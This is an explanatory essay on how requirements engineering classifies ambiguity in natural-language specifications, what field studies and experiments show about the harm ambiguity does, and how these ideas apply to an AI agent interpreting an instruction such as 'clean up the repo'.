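# Ambiguity classes from requirements engineering and the misreading of instructions by AI agents

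## How requirements engineering sorts ambiguity

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out and stating what a system must do. A requirement is one such statement, for example that a library's loan system must notify members before their membership lapses. A requirements specification lists a system's requirements and what its builders may assume about the environment it will run in. Programmers build from this document and testers check the finished system against it, often after its writers have moved to other projects and can no longer answer questions.

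Most requirements documents are written in ordinary language. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) cites an online survey of businesses by the University of Trento, in which 71.8% of the documents available for requirements analysis were in common natural language, 15.9% in a structured form of it and 5.3% in a formal language. Text in ordinary language can be ambiguous, meaning that readers can reasonably understand it in two or more distinct ways. *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) points out that a customer and a developer may read the same requirement differently without realizing that they disagree.

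An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run commands or edit files. Its user usually states the task in a sentence or two of ordinary language, such as "clean up the repo" (the repository, which stores a software project's files and their history). The agent then acts on some reading of those words, roughly like a programmer who has a specification but cannot ask its author about it. Requirements engineers have long had names for the ways such a reader goes wrong. Whether these names also fit agents' mistakes depends partly on what the names mean, and requirements engineers do not fully agree on that.

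### Four classes from linguistics

Two computer scientists and a lawyer with a doctorate in mathematics wrote the 2003 handbook for people who draft specifications or contracts, because both have to cover every contingency in ordinary prose. They took their main classes of ambiguity from linguistics, computational linguistics and philosophy.

Lexical ambiguity occurs when a word has more than one meaning. Berry and colleagues distinguish homonymy from polysemy. Homonyms are unrelated words that share a form, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. A polysemous word has several related senses, as "green" can describe a colour or an unripe fruit. Some polysemy follows a regular pattern. "Building" and "writing", for example, can each refer to a process or its product.

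A sentence is syntactically ambiguous when its words are clear but it has more than one possible grammatical structure. For example, in "The police shot the rioters with guns", "with guns" can describe the rioters or the shooting.

A sentence is semantically ambiguous, in the handbook's sense, when it has more than one logical form even though its words and grammar are clear. This includes scope ambiguity, which arises when words such as "all", "a" or "not" can be ordered in more than one way in the logic of a sentence. "All linguists prefer a theory" can mean that all linguists prefer the same theory, or that each linguist prefers some theory, perhaps a different one.

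A sentence is pragmatically ambiguous when it has several meanings in its context, which covers the surrounding sentences, the situation, and what the writer and reader know and expect. One form is deictic ambiguity, where a word such as "here" or "now" has more than one possible point of reference. Another is referential ambiguity, where a pronoun or description could refer to more than one thing. In "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", "they" could be the trucks or the roads. Berry and colleagues place referential ambiguity on the border between semantic and pragmatic ambiguity, because the possible referents may be in the same sentence or elsewhere in the discourse. They exclude the rest of pragmatics, including what speakers imply and the acts they perform by speaking, as irrelevant to contracts and requirements.

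### What lies beside the four classes

Readers often call a text ambiguous when it is vague. A word is vague if it has borderline cases. For example, a man 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely will not settle the question. In a specification, a requirement is vague if nobody can tell how to measure whether the system fulfils it. "Fast response time" is a common example. The writer can specify a number instead, though Berry and colleagues remark that an arbitrary number may miss what the customer cared about.

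Generality is different from ambiguity. A general word has a single sense that covers different cases, and the speaker can always add detail. "Cousin" covers both male and female cousins, and "Sue is visiting her cousin" is clear even if neither speaker nor hearer thinks about the cousin's sex. With "We finally reached the bank," however, speaker and hearer have to pick the same meaning of "bank." The handbook covers vagueness but leaves out generality, because a general word only seems ambiguous relative to what its writer and reader expect.

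Berry and colleagues also describe language error, which they treat as a further kind of pragmatic ambiguity. "Every light has their switch" contains a common grammatical error that leaves the reader unable to tell whether the lights share one switch or have one each. By the strict rule for placing "only", "I only saw one movie today" means that the speaker saw the movie but did not hear it. Two people will understand each other if they both follow the rule or both ignore it. Problems arise when only one of them knows the rule, or when a careful reader does not know how careful the writer was.

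These are all ambiguities in language, which an attentive reader could in principle catch. The computer scientists Schneider, Martin and Tsai distinguished them from software-engineering ambiguities, which lie in the system and its behaviour. Only a reader who knows the domain can spot those. For instance, a rule for shutting off pumps at a certain water level seems clear to a reader who doesn't know that there are waves in the tank.

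### Overlaps and rival schemes

The four classes can overlap, as Berry and colleagues warn. "Every student thinks she is a genius" combines scope, referential and deictic ambiguity, because "she" may refer to each student in turn or to one particular woman identified by the context. The handbook lists coordination ambiguity, where the grouping of "and" or "or" is unclear, both as a kind of syntactic ambiguity and as a cause of semantic ambiguity. Some overlap is hard to avoid because a reader has to interpret the words, grammar, logic and context of every sentence, and a single phrase can be unclear at several of these levels.

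A few years later Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues, in *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement in Natural Language Requirements*, kept the traditional four types and added two of equal rank, software-engineering ambiguity and language error. They were planning software to find ambiguous sentences, and they divided the types by what a program of the time could handle. One tool would measure lexical and syntactic ambiguity, and a second would look for pragmatic, software-engineering and language-error cases. They left semantic ambiguity aside except where lexical or syntactic signs revealed it, because handling it properly requires a machine to understand language.

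They also manually inspected a seventeen-sentence specification for a video rental shop. The most common problems were passive verbs with no stated actor, definite articles with nothing to refer back to, and synonyms. In one sentence, a tape's bar code is "entered into the system", which either the customer or a clerk might do. Elsewhere the text switches between "video" and "tape", and only someone who knows the trade can be fairly sure that they are the same object. Synonymy is almost the reverse of lexical ambiguity, since two words refer to one thing. The defects that a careful inspector records do not correspond exactly to the types of ambiguity.

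In *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering* (2019), Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues changed the categories more radically. They describe interpretation as a sequence in which the reader maps the text to a grammatical structure and that structure to a meaning, which then leads to an implementation. Their example is "The system shall delete the user and send the notification within a month". The time limit may apply to the notification alone or to the deletion as well, and brackets would show which. They argue that brackets for grouping and index numbers for pronouns would remove coordination, scope and referential ambiguity from English, so all three are syntactic. Semantic ambiguity is then what remains once the words and structure are fixed. Even with brackets, a programmer might wonder whether "send" requires proof of delivery or whether printing a letter for someone to post would be enough.

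The argument is convincing for coordination, where the brackets mark a grouping in English grammar. It is less convincing for scope, because "All linguists prefer a theory" has only one plausible grammatical structure, and the brackets that would separate its readings belong to a logical formula. Gervasi and colleagues are also not quite consistent about pronoun ambiguity. They class it as syntactic when the text contains an antecedent, but later describe it as semantic when discussing customer interviews.

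| Phenomenon | Berry and colleagues | Gervasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear grouping of "and" or "or" | Syntactic, and also a cause of semantic ambiguity | Syntactic |
| Logical order of "all", "a", "not" | Semantic | Syntactic |
| Pronoun with two possible antecedents | Border of semantic and pragmatic | Syntactic in one passage, semantic in another |
| Meaning that depends on context | Pragmatic | Outside the framework, apart from informal remarks on interviews |
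| Borderline cases | Vagueness, within the handbook's subject | Vagueness, a separate phenomenon |

Failure counts by class will therefore differ between schemes, even when everyone agrees on what each sentence could mean. The phenomena in the left-hand column vary less from scheme to scheme than the labels do.

### Faulty expression or missing information

A deeper disagreement is about what ambiguity is. Gause and Weinberg, whose 1989 book *Exploring Requirements* is a common reference in the field, attributed it to errors of communication between writer and reader and to missing information. Their example is a request for a means of protecting a small group of people from the hostile elements of their environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle or a space station would meet the request. The wording is mostly clear, except perhaps for "small group", which might mean five people or a hundred.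 The readings differ because the request doesn't specify cost, material, size, weight, the kind of environment or what the people will be doing inside.

Berry and colleagues confine their handbook to faulty expression, but they report a definition by Harwell and others that covers both faulty expression and lack of detail. Harwell and others observe that an inspector can find bad grammar without knowing who will read the document, but can measure lack of detail only in relation to a set of readers, because the damage depends on what those readers automatically assume from their background.

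Some of the disagreement over how much ambiguity to tolerate in requirements thus arises because people use the word for different things. Davis and Parnas, who hold that a specification should contain no ambiguity, mean faulty expression, while Goguen and Mullery, who accept some for a while, mean missing information. Goguen argues that it is unwise to force early decisions on trade-offs that nobody has yet explored. Mullery argues that requirements keep changing, so a text with every gap closed would be ruinous to maintain.

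Chantree (2007), in *Identifying nocuous ambiguity in natural language requirements*, quotes a rule from Kamsties and colleagues for telling incomplete requirements from ambiguous ones. Under this rule, an incomplete requirement needs more information, while an ambiguous one needs only rephrasing. Chantree does not think the rule always holds, because adding information can also resolve an ambiguity.

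Gervasi and colleagues acknowledge that Gause and Weinberg recognised different reasons for missing information, but object that the pair still defined ambiguity by missing information and communication errors, and did not explore how it can arise separately from words, grammar and meaning. Their framework separates ambiguity from abstraction and absence. Abstraction is leaving out detail. Someone who writes "within a month" may not care whether that means thirty days or thirty-one, and leaving it open saves work. Absence is the extreme case of abstraction, where the text omits a point entirely. The specimen requirement doesn't give the wording of the notification, but the finished system has to send particular words, so somebody must find out what they should be or make them up.

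The choice of definition matters a great deal for short instructions. An underspecified instruction leaves open something that affects the result. If missing information counts as ambiguity, every such instruction is ambiguous and the category becomes very large, but if only faulty expression counts, many are not ambiguous because they are written in good English.

### Ten readers and an eleventh

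Under the standard recommended by the engineering body IEEE, a specification is unambiguous if and only if each requirement in it "has only one interpretation". Berry and colleagues object that no specification could meet this standard, since someone will always understand a sentence differently from someone else. They compare ambiguity to software bugs, which every program has, though people still get useful work out of programs. A project can instead hope for a specification that enough of the implementors, customers and users understand well enough to build a system that mostly does what they expect.

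Davis proposed testing a sentence from a specification by asking each of ten people what it means. If they give more than one interpretation, the sentence is probably ambiguous. One of his own examples, "For up to 12 aircraft, the small display format shall be used," would very likely fail, because readers will disagree about whether "up to 12" includes the twelfth aircraft.

Berry and colleagues object in their handbook that an eleventh reader may find a reading that the first ten missed. Software testing has the same limit, because a failed test proves that there is a fault but a passed test proves very little. Berry and colleagues would also drop Davis's "probably", because a sentence that ten readers interpret in two ways is certainly ambiguous. Davis's test also doesn't specify which ten people to ask, and ten programmers might agree on a reading that no customer would recognise.

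Some evidence suggests that the ambiguities found depend on who is looking for them. Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues had two reviewers listen to a set of interviews between customers and analysts, then compared the ambiguities the reviewers noticed with those the analysts had noticed. The two matched in only 26% of cases, and in 46% the reviewers found an ambiguity that the analyst had not detected. The study was exploratory and had only two reviewers, so the percentages are a rough indication. Ambiguity also depends on the reader's purpose. Gervasi and colleagues point out that two readings of a feature may lead to different programs that cost the same to build, in which case the requirement is ambiguous for the programmer but not for whoever is estimating the budget.

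### Unconscious disambiguation and nocuous ambiguity

Each of Davis's ten readers may be certain of the meaning, and the ambiguity becomes visible only when someone compares their answers. Berry and colleagues use the term unconscious disambiguation for taking the first meaning that comes to mind without noticing that there are others. Don Gause put it among the five most important sources of requirements failure, alongside badly managed conflict and not knowing who is responsible for what.

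The writer often misses the ambiguity too, having had one meaning in mind all along. Kiyavitskaya and colleagues, who prefer the word "subconscious" for this unnoticed choice of one meaning, describe what can follow at each stage of a project when the choice is wrong. An analyst specifies the wrong system, an implementer turns a correct specification into the wrong program, and a tester may pass wrong answers or reject right ones. Expertise only partly protects against this. Chantree cites the linguist van Deemter's observation that specialists may read a phrase in a sense specific to their field while outsiders assume the everyday sense is the only one, with neither group aware of the other's reading.

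Gervasi and colleagues use the month-long deadline to show why it matters whether the writer and the programmer notice an ambiguity. Suppose the writer left "month" loose on purpose. A programmer who realises this adds thirty days to today's date. One who does not may build a full calendar with leap years and varying month lengths, which is correct but unnecessary. If the writer left it loose by accident, only one reading is right. A programmer who sees several readings and assumes all are acceptable may choose a wrong one, and if neither side notices the ambiguity, the program will be right only by luck.

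Many ambiguities do no harm because nearly everyone resolves them the same way. Chantree calls these innocuous, and calls an ambiguity nocuous when readers interpret it differently. Nocuous ambiguity is acknowledged if readers notice that a sentence has more than one reading, and unacknowledged if they read it differently without realizing that other readings exist. Chantree considers unacknowledged ambiguity more dangerous because nobody has a reason to ask about it. He reports a case study by Kamsties in which people who turned requirements into more formal models resolved 57% of the known ambiguities correctly without remarking on them and misread another 20%.

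Chantree uses human judgement to decide which ambiguities are nocuous. He took phrases with unclear coordination from a collection of real requirements and asked a panel of judges how they read each one. In "Assumptions and dependencies that are of importance", for example, the last clause may describe the dependencies alone or the assumptions too. An ambiguity counts as nocuous when the judges' disagreement passes an adjustable cut-off, which he calls an ambiguity threshold. The threshold reflects how much ambiguity a project can tolerate, which is very little for a safety-critical system and more where checking every doubtful phrase would take more effort than it saved. He also wrote heuristics to predict the judges' verdicts from word statistics and features of the text, and at suitable thresholds these improved accuracy by 28% over the baselines.

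Gervasi and colleagues object that a distinction based on readers' preferences leaves out what the writer intended. Chantree assumes that the reading nearly everyone prefers is generally the one the author had in mind. That is usually true, but a panel can unanimously prefer the wrong reading, and its agreement would then hide the error. The objection is especially strong for instructions to an agent, because the agent is often the only reader and the correct reading is whatever the user meant.

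## How an ambiguous requirement becomes a software defect, and how often

### From sentence to faulty program

Suppose a requirement tells a programmer to use the average of a voltage but doesn't say which measurements to include. The writer meant the last hundred and didn't notice that the sentence allowed other interpretations. *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents* (Berry, 2007) calls this subconscious ambiguation. The programmer assumes the last ten, and the program runs and produces plausible output.

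Someone may still catch the mistake. Before any programming starts, a reviewer might ask which measurements to average. Later, a tester who works out the expected result from the same sentence may assume a hundred, so the test fails and people reread the text. If the tester assumes ten, the test passes, and perhaps nobody notices the mistake until the product is in use. An ambiguity therefore causes a lasting defect only if its readings lead to different programs, the programmer picks the wrong one, and everyone who checks the work makes the same choice or misses the difference.

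"Average" is a real example from the car-parts maker Bosch. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski analysed 588 defects that Bosch engineers had recorded over four and a half years in the system requirements for a voltage converter for hybrid cars. They classed 48 as ambiguous, compared with 205 as incorrect and 154 as incomplete.

Engineers found 41 of the 48 ambiguous requirements in the requirements review and four more in design reviews or later work on the requirements. They found one in system testing and the last two in vehicle tests. An ambiguity found in a design review took about three hours to fix. The two found in vehicle tests took about 23 hours each, because engineers also had to change the program and test it again. The seven ambiguities missed in the first review took an average of 11 hours each to fix, compared with 29 for inconsistent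 requirements and 17 for incomplete ones.

Bosch took more care than many companies would. A test engineer attended every requirements review, and the writers phrased functional requirements for later translation into a restricted English with a formal meaning. The records include only the ambiguities that somebody noticed. If the writer, programmer and tester all misread "average" in the same way, there would be no defect report to count. The classification is also approximate, since there was only 75% agreement in a check of sixteen of the reports.

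### A failed project with an ambiguous specification

*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) investigates a failed project in which ambiguity seemed a likely cause of the failure. A contractor had spent more than 40,000 hours, or about 21 person-years, on a data-processing system initially estimated at 10,000 hours. The project began in December 2007 and was cancelled in May 2009, after an independent test team reported over 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that unclear requirements had caused many of them.

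The specification was written in Dutch and contained 279 requirements. De Bruijn and Dekkers drew a sample of 102 from its various categories and first measured how ambiguous they were. Two requirements engineers and a software engineer, none of whom knew the project, each wrote down what they thought every requirement meant. They then compared their answers in a meeting. This was in effect Davis's test with three readers instead of ten. The readers interpreted 66 of the 102 requirements differently, and for 25 of these all three interpretations differed.

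Separately, two reviewers went through the sample with a checklist from Berry and colleagues' handbook and found 82 ambiguous requirements. The most common types were as follows, with some requirements counted under more than one:

| Type | Requirements, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | 58 |
| Language error | 32 |
| Coordination ambiguity | 11 |
| Scope ambiguity | 9 |
| Attachment ambiguity | 8 |

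The sentence about the rioters with guns has an attachment ambiguity, which is a type of syntactic ambiguity. One requirement in the sample was for an "overview of old and new values with difference percentages", where the percentages might belong with only the new values or with both.

The two methods did not pick out the same sentences. For more than a quarter of the sample, the reviewers had found an ambiguity but the panel agreed on a single reading, which would make those ambiguities innocuous in Chantree's terms. The panel also disagreed about ten requirements that the reviewers had passed as clear. The researchers rechecked five of the ten and found that three contained a scope or coordination ambiguity the reviewers had missed, so the true counts for those two types are probably somewhat higher. Vagueness, which is not ambiguity in the strict sense, would still be the most common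 by a wide margin.

The specification was clearly poor, but that did not prove that its wording had caused the failure. The test team had reported 256 issues, of which 125 were blocking or urgent. De Bruijn and Dekkers set aside 16 that concerned matters such as missing product documentation, and examined 40 of the remaining 109. They blamed ambiguity for an issue only if it met four conditions:

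1. The program satisfies the requirement.
2. The test team rejects the program because it reads the requirement differently, and its reading is also valid.
3. The test team respects the contractor's freedom to choose a solution where the requirement leaves that choice open.
4. Clearer wording would have prevented the difference in interpretation.

The first condition excludes ordinary programming mistakes, and the second requires a conflict between two defensible readings. The third excludes cases where testers understand a requirement as the contractor does but prefer another solution. The fourth requires that the text be at fault. With small changes, the same conditions apply to an AI agent's mistakes.

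One contested issue shows how the conditions work. A requirement, deliberately vague about which keys to use, was that users could control the application by keyboard. The contractor had built keyboard controls that let a user do without the mouse, but the testers reported that keyboard control was not possible. They had expected certain other key commands, so the first two conditions held. But their comments showed that they understood the requirement as the contractor did and did not know about the existing controls. De Bruijn and Dekkers classed the issue as a feature that the testers had not found.

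Only one of the 40 issues met all four conditions. The testers had complained that a batch file took too long to process, and the requirement was only that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame" without slowing normal business. The contractor spent roughly 550 hours, about 2% of the budget overrun, making the system faster and still did not know what speed the customer would accept.

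In 27 other cases the contractor admitted that the program behaved wrongly. Five issues matched no requirement, three concerned features that the testers had not found, three could not be reproduced, and the last was a request for a new feature.

The one positive case was vague, so by this test no issue in the sample came from a sentence with two distinct meanings. This result depends heavily on the definition of ambiguity, though. When the researchers rechecked 13 of the 27 admitted faults, they could find no requirement for nine of them. The testers had suggested reasonable improvements, and the contractor had accepted them as bugs. Together with the five issues that matched no requirement, this means at least 14 of the 40 issues concerned something the specification did not mention. Gause and Weinberg, who count missing information as ambiguity, could attribute many more of the issues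 to ambiguity.

The figure of one in 40 comes from a sample that was only partly random. De Bruijn and Dekkers read all 109 issues, picked five because they looked like the result of ambiguity, and drew the other 35 at random. If anything, this should make the proportion too high. The random draw could still have missed a few cases, but it could hardly have missed so many that ambiguity accounted for most of the blocking issues.

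The four conditions compare the contractor's reading with the testers' reading, so they miss any requirement that both misunderstood in the same way. The testers would have had nothing to report, and because the project was cancelled, no users would discover such errors later.

Another reason for caution is that everyone knew the specification was bad. The contractor considered it unclear from the start, held workshops with the customer that took 180 hours, and wrote an elaborate design to settle what the specification left unclear, though the customer never formally approved the design. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that people ask questions when a document is visibly poor, and that a document with a good reputation might be more dangerous because its readers would see no need to ask.

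They also tried to repair five requirements that both the panel and the reviewers had found ambiguous. Rewriting them by the handbook's rules took half a day and raised their average length from 25 words to 46. The panel then agreed on the meaning of four of the five. However, the new wording imposed particular solutions where the customer had been willing to leave the choice open, and nobody had checked whether it expressed what the customer wanted.

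### Looking for ambiguities that survive review

A study of more projects had similar results. Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, gathered data on 40 industrial projects and found no correlation between requirement ambiguity and project success. Their root-cause analysis also found that ambiguity did not produce more defects in the test phase. Berry, the handbook's lead author, co-wrote the paper.

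Failing to find a correlation is weaker evidence than tracing a cause. Projects succeed or fail for many reasons, and a team with a confusing specification may work harder to clarify it, which would hide the effect. Philippo and colleagues also interviewed experts and listed nine factors that raise or lower the risk from ambiguous requirements, so they did not conclude that ambiguity is always harmless.

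Berry later challenged these findings. In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) point out that both earlier investigations examined a small random sample of the ambiguities in a specification. If one ambiguity in several hundred leads to a serious defect, such a sample will probably miss it. They therefore deliberately looked for the kinds of ambiguity that reviewers were least likely to have discussed. They call these persistent ambiguities because people who don't know that a construction can be read in two ways won't raise it, however many meetings they hold.

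The work began as a doctoral thesis that Ribeiro (2016) wrote under Berry's supervision at the University of Waterloo. She searched three specifications for words that often signal five such kinds, and judged each instance in its context. Pronouns and words such as "this" and "those" occurred 576 times, and 11 were ambiguous. She found six ambiguities among 1,462 plurals and related words such as "all" and "each", and one among 150 uses of "only", "also", "even" and "just". She found none in comparisons with "than" or conditions such as "if so".

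One of Ribeiro's examples of a plural ambiguity is a module that "summarizes corporate, charity, non-profit, and personal tax laws". The module might produce one combined summary or four separate ones, and a programmer could easily build either without stopping to consider the other. Across the three specifications, she found one persistent ambiguity per 15 pages on average, but the rate varied from one in about three pages to one in 56.

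She then asked the chief requirements engineer of each project about the ambiguities most likely to have caused damage. None of the three had noticed them, which supports the idea that reviews overlook these constructions, but none reported expensive harm either. The requirements engineers on each project had apparently all read them the same way without realizing that another reading was possible.

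This is a fairly strong result, since the search was designed to find harm and found none. Its weakness is that it relies on witnesses, and a chief engineer would remember a costly failure but might not connect it with a sentence that had always seemed clear. Ribeiro and Berry conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to bring everyone to the same interpretation, consciously or not. They also conclude that searching for persistent ambiguities may be an effective and efficient way to limit damage. That is hard to reconcile with three projects where, by the thesis's own estimate, not searching would have been cheapest.

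### Experiments on pronouns and passive verbs

Experiments are less reassuring, at least for pronouns. In *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality*, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people from universities and industry to draw a domain model for each of four one-sentence requirements. A domain model is a diagram of the things a system deals with and the associations between them, which a programmer might use as a plan. One requirement had no planted defect, one was in the passive voice, one contained an ambiguous pronoun, and one had both defects.

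In one of Frattini and colleagues' examples, a data processing unit stores telemetric data for scientific evaluation, and "therefore, it needs to comply with the FAIR principles of data storage". Grammatically, "it" could be the unit, the data or the evaluation. A reader who chooses wrongly will attach the rule to the wrong box in the diagram, which is the kind of error they counted as a wrong association.

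They fitted a statistical model to the results, also accounting for each participant's experience, knowledge of the subject and time spent. They then used it to predict errors with and without each defect. The table gives the share of predictions in which the defect led to more errors than the clean requirement, followed by the share in which it led to fewer.

| Defect | Wrong associations: more / fewer | Missing associations: more / fewer |
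|---|---|---|
| Passive voice | 11.5% / 10.5% | 45.0% / 25.0% |
| Ambiguous pronoun | 44.6% / 5.2% | 51.2% / 20.2% |
| Both | 31.5% / 6.9% | 49.4% / 22.2% |

An ambiguous pronoun made wrong associations much more likely, while the passive voice made almost no difference. The pronoun did not noticeably slow people down. This fits unconscious disambiguation, because a reader who saw two possible meanings would probably stop to weigh them. However, participants were not asked what they had noticed.

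The passive voice made people somewhat more likely to leave out an association. Femmer and colleagues had found the same in an earlier experiment with 15 students. Passive requirements there did not lead to missing actors, although the passive often hides who does what. When Frattini and colleagues reanalysed that experiment, the effect on associations shrank and was no longer statistically significant. In a study by Krisch and colleagues, domain experts judged most passive requirements unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied the missing actor. Passive verbs were one of the most common problems in the video-shop specification that Kiyavitskaya and colleagues inspected, so a frequent defect is not necessarily harmful.

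An experiment that Kamsties and others published in 2005, cited by Frattini and colleagues, gives some independent support to the finding on pronouns. Students translated requirements into more formal specifications and resolved between 20% and 37% of the ambiguous pronouns incorrectly. Formalizing a text forces the writer to choose a referent, but it doesn't necessarily expose the ambiguity. The students often chose the wrong referent, and their specifications no longer showed that the original was ambiguous.

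Both experiments were small. Frattini and colleagues used only four sentences, one for each condition, so some peculiarity of the sentence with the pronoun might explain part of the effect they found. Knowing more about the subject seemed to help participants avoid the wrong reading, but there was too little data to be sure.

### Why projects show less harm than experiments

The experiments and field studies are compatible because they measure different stages between requirement and defect. The experiments count a misreading as soon as someone makes it. For example, they count a participant connecting the wrong boxes in a diagram, even though a design review might well remove that error. Field studies count the problems that remain after colleagues, customers and testers have had a chance to correct them. At Bosch, seven of 48 ambiguous requirements remained after the first review, and three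 by the time of testing.

The readers also had different means of resolving an ambiguity. Participants in Frattini and colleagues' experiment worked from isolated sentences, and the researchers told them not to communicate with each other. The contractor in the failed project could call a workshop, and requirements engineers who have worked together for years tend to share assumptions about what a phrase means. An agent that starts work from one line of instructions without asking questions is closer to the experiment's participants, although it may find some of the context in the surrounding files.

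Ambiguity is also more common in experiments than in practice. Frattini and colleagues put an ambiguous pronoun in two of their four sentences, whereas Ribeiro found 11 ambiguous cases among 576 pronouns and similar words. A defect that causes many errors where it occurs may still cause few in a long document that rarely contains it.

Some of the gap arises because field studies leave out the cost of avoiding defects, which a project can incur even when ambiguity causes almost none. The 180 hours of workshops in the failed project were part of its budget and were not counted as defects, and de Bruijn and Dekkers could not tell how much of the overrun was spent on clarifying the requirements. Field studies also miss errors that everyone shares, because these look like agreement. The experimenters had a model answer, so they could see when a participant's diagram was wrong.

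### Which classes anyone has tested

Most research on requirements quality proposes ways to find or remove defects and assumes the defects are harmful. In an earlier survey, Frattini and colleagues found that only 18% of the publications they sampled had determined the effects of a defect empirically. In a review, Bano found that just two of 28 investigations had examined empirically whether detecting ambiguity matters.

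For individual classes the evidence is thinner still. The table follows the handbook's categories, which put misplaced "only" and confusing plurals under language error.

| Kind of ambiguity | How often inspectors found it | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Not among the five most common types in the failed project | No separate test |
| Attachment | 8 of 102 requirements | No separate test |
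| Coordination | 11 of 102 requirements | No separate test of defects, though Chantree's judges disagreed about the meaning |
| Scope | 9 of 102 requirements | No separate test |
| Referential | 11 cases in Ribeiro's three specifications | Two experiments found frequent misreadings, but chief engineers reported no costly damage |
| Language error | 32 of 102 requirements, and 7 cases in Ribeiro's specifications | Chief engineers reported no costly damage |
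| Vagueness | 58 of 102 requirements | One issue in the failed project, at a cost of about 550 hours |

Controlled tests have covered only referential ambiguity, and only in the form of pronouns. The results may be quite different for descriptions that could fit several objects, such as "the server" in a building with three of them, because a reader can sometimes work out which one is meant by looking at the building. The evidence that lexical, syntactic and scope ambiguity harm software projects still consists mostly of examples and the advice of experienced engineers.

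## Words with several meanings and words that leave too much open

If told to "clean up the repo", one agent might reformat the code and another might delete half the branches. This need not be lexical ambiguity, because a word can have many applications without having many meanings. A user can resolve lexical ambiguity by choosing a clearer word, but needs to add information when a word leaves too much open.

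### The identity test

Linguists use an identity test to tell ambiguous words from general ones. The test uses phrases such as "so did", which carry over the meaning of an earlier phrase. "Ann went to the bank and so did Ben" can mean that they both went to the river or that they both went to see a lender. Except as a joke, it can't mean that Ann went to the river and Ben went to see a lender, so "bank" is ambiguous. "Sue is visiting her cousin and so is Tom" is acceptable even if Sue's cousin is a woman and Tom's is a man, so "cousin" is general.

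Suppose Ann reformatted some code and Ben deleted unneeded branches. "Ann cleaned up the repo and so did Ben" still sounds acceptable, though a listener might be surprised by how different their work was. By this test, "clean up" is general rather than ambiguous, with one broad sense, roughly to remove mess or put things in order.

The test doesn't separate generality from vagueness, since "Ann is tall and so is Ben" is fine even if Ben is much taller. For Berry and colleagues, the only difference is that a vague word has borderline cases. In practice many words are both. "Clean up" covers several kinds of work, and it is unclear whether correcting one misspelt comment would count. Gleich, Creighton and Kof's *Ambiguity Detection* uses a looser definition, under which "clean up" is simply vague because it has a single grammatical meaning but leaves room for interpretation.

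The instruction "clean up the repo" is clear English, but it doesn't specify whether to format files or delete them. An agent has to choose before it can carry out the instruction, because it must run particular commands on particular files.

### What "clean up" leaves open

Imagine a small repository for an online shop, with these contents:

- `app.py`, working code with an untidy layout and a function, `apply_coupon`, that nothing else in the main code calls
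- `refunds.py`, working code with an hour's changes that nobody has yet saved to the project's history in Git
- `prices_old.py`, last year's price rules, which `refunds.py` still uses
- `notes.txt` and `tmp/import.csv`, a to-do list and a half-imported customer list, neither of which Git tracks
- `build/`, a folder of files that a program can generate again
- `coupon-test`, a branch (a separate line of work) that nobody has touched for eight months

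The table shows what an agent would do on six plausible readings of "clean up".

| Reading | Deletes | Moves | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format the code | Nothing | Nothing | The layout of the three Python files |
| Remove dead code | `apply_coupon` | Nothing | `app.py`, which loses the function |
| Sort files into folders | Nothing | `notes.txt` and `prices_old.py` | The line in `refunds.py` that loads the old prices |
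| Remove generated files | `build/` | Nothing | Nothing |
| Remove abandoned work | `coupon-test` | Nothing | Nothing |
| Return to the last version saved in Git | `notes.txt` and `tmp/import.csv` | Nothing | `refunds.py`, which loses an hour's changes |

Most of these readings are compatible. Ann could format the code, sort the files and delete `build/`, and together they would count as one cleanup of the repo. The user might want several of these done, or might not mind which. In Gervasi and colleagues' terms, this could be deliberate abstraction, where the writer leaves out a detail to save work.

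The readings carry very different risks. A user who dislikes the new layout can usually get the old one back, but Git can't restore `notes.txt` because it never had a copy. The agent can't tell from the verb how much the user is prepared to lose.

Replacing "clean up" with "tidy" would not help, because "tidy" is just as general. The instruction is therefore incomplete rather than ambiguous by Kamsties and colleagues' rule. One way to add information is an inverse requirement, Berry and colleagues' term for a statement of what the system will not do. Their example is a vending machine that "offers refreshing drinks" but does not offer tea, coffee or alcoholic drinks. A user could write, "Clean up the repo, but don't delete anything that Git can't restore." This rules out the last reading in the table. It would also protect `build/` if Git doesn't track that folder, even though the user would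 hardly mind losing it.

An automatic requirements checker might not warn the user about the verb. Gleich and colleagues built one partly from the handbook's lists of troublesome words. Those lists contain adjectives such as "efficient" and "user-friendly", and connecting words such as "or" and "after", but almost no verbs apart from "include" and auxiliaries such as "should". The tool also flags every adjective and adverb, because people who reviewed documents by hand found many more of them unclear than the handbook listed. It would therefore flag "old", "unused" and "temporary", which users often add to say what an agent should clean up.

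### "Old", "unused" and "temporary"

A file that nobody has edited for eight months may be old in a project that changes daily and fairly recent in one that gets two updates a year. Similarly, Berry and colleagues note that a man who is tall in one population would be short on a professional basketball team. Even within one project, inspection can't show the exact age at which a file becomes old.

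A user might therefore ask the agent to delete the clearly old files and check before deleting doubtful ones. This is sensible, but it doesn't remove the vagueness because, according to the handbook, it is also unclear where the borderline cases begin. The agent still has to decide which files are clearly old, though fewer people would miss the files near that boundary.

"Old" is ambiguous as well as vague, because it can mean aged or superseded. "This file is old and so is that one" sounds wrong if the first dates from 2015 and the second was written yesterday but has just been replaced. A cut-off such as ninety days settles how aged a file must be, but it doesn't help identify superseded files. In the invented repository, `prices_old.py` is old in the sense of superseded, and deleting it would break the refunds.

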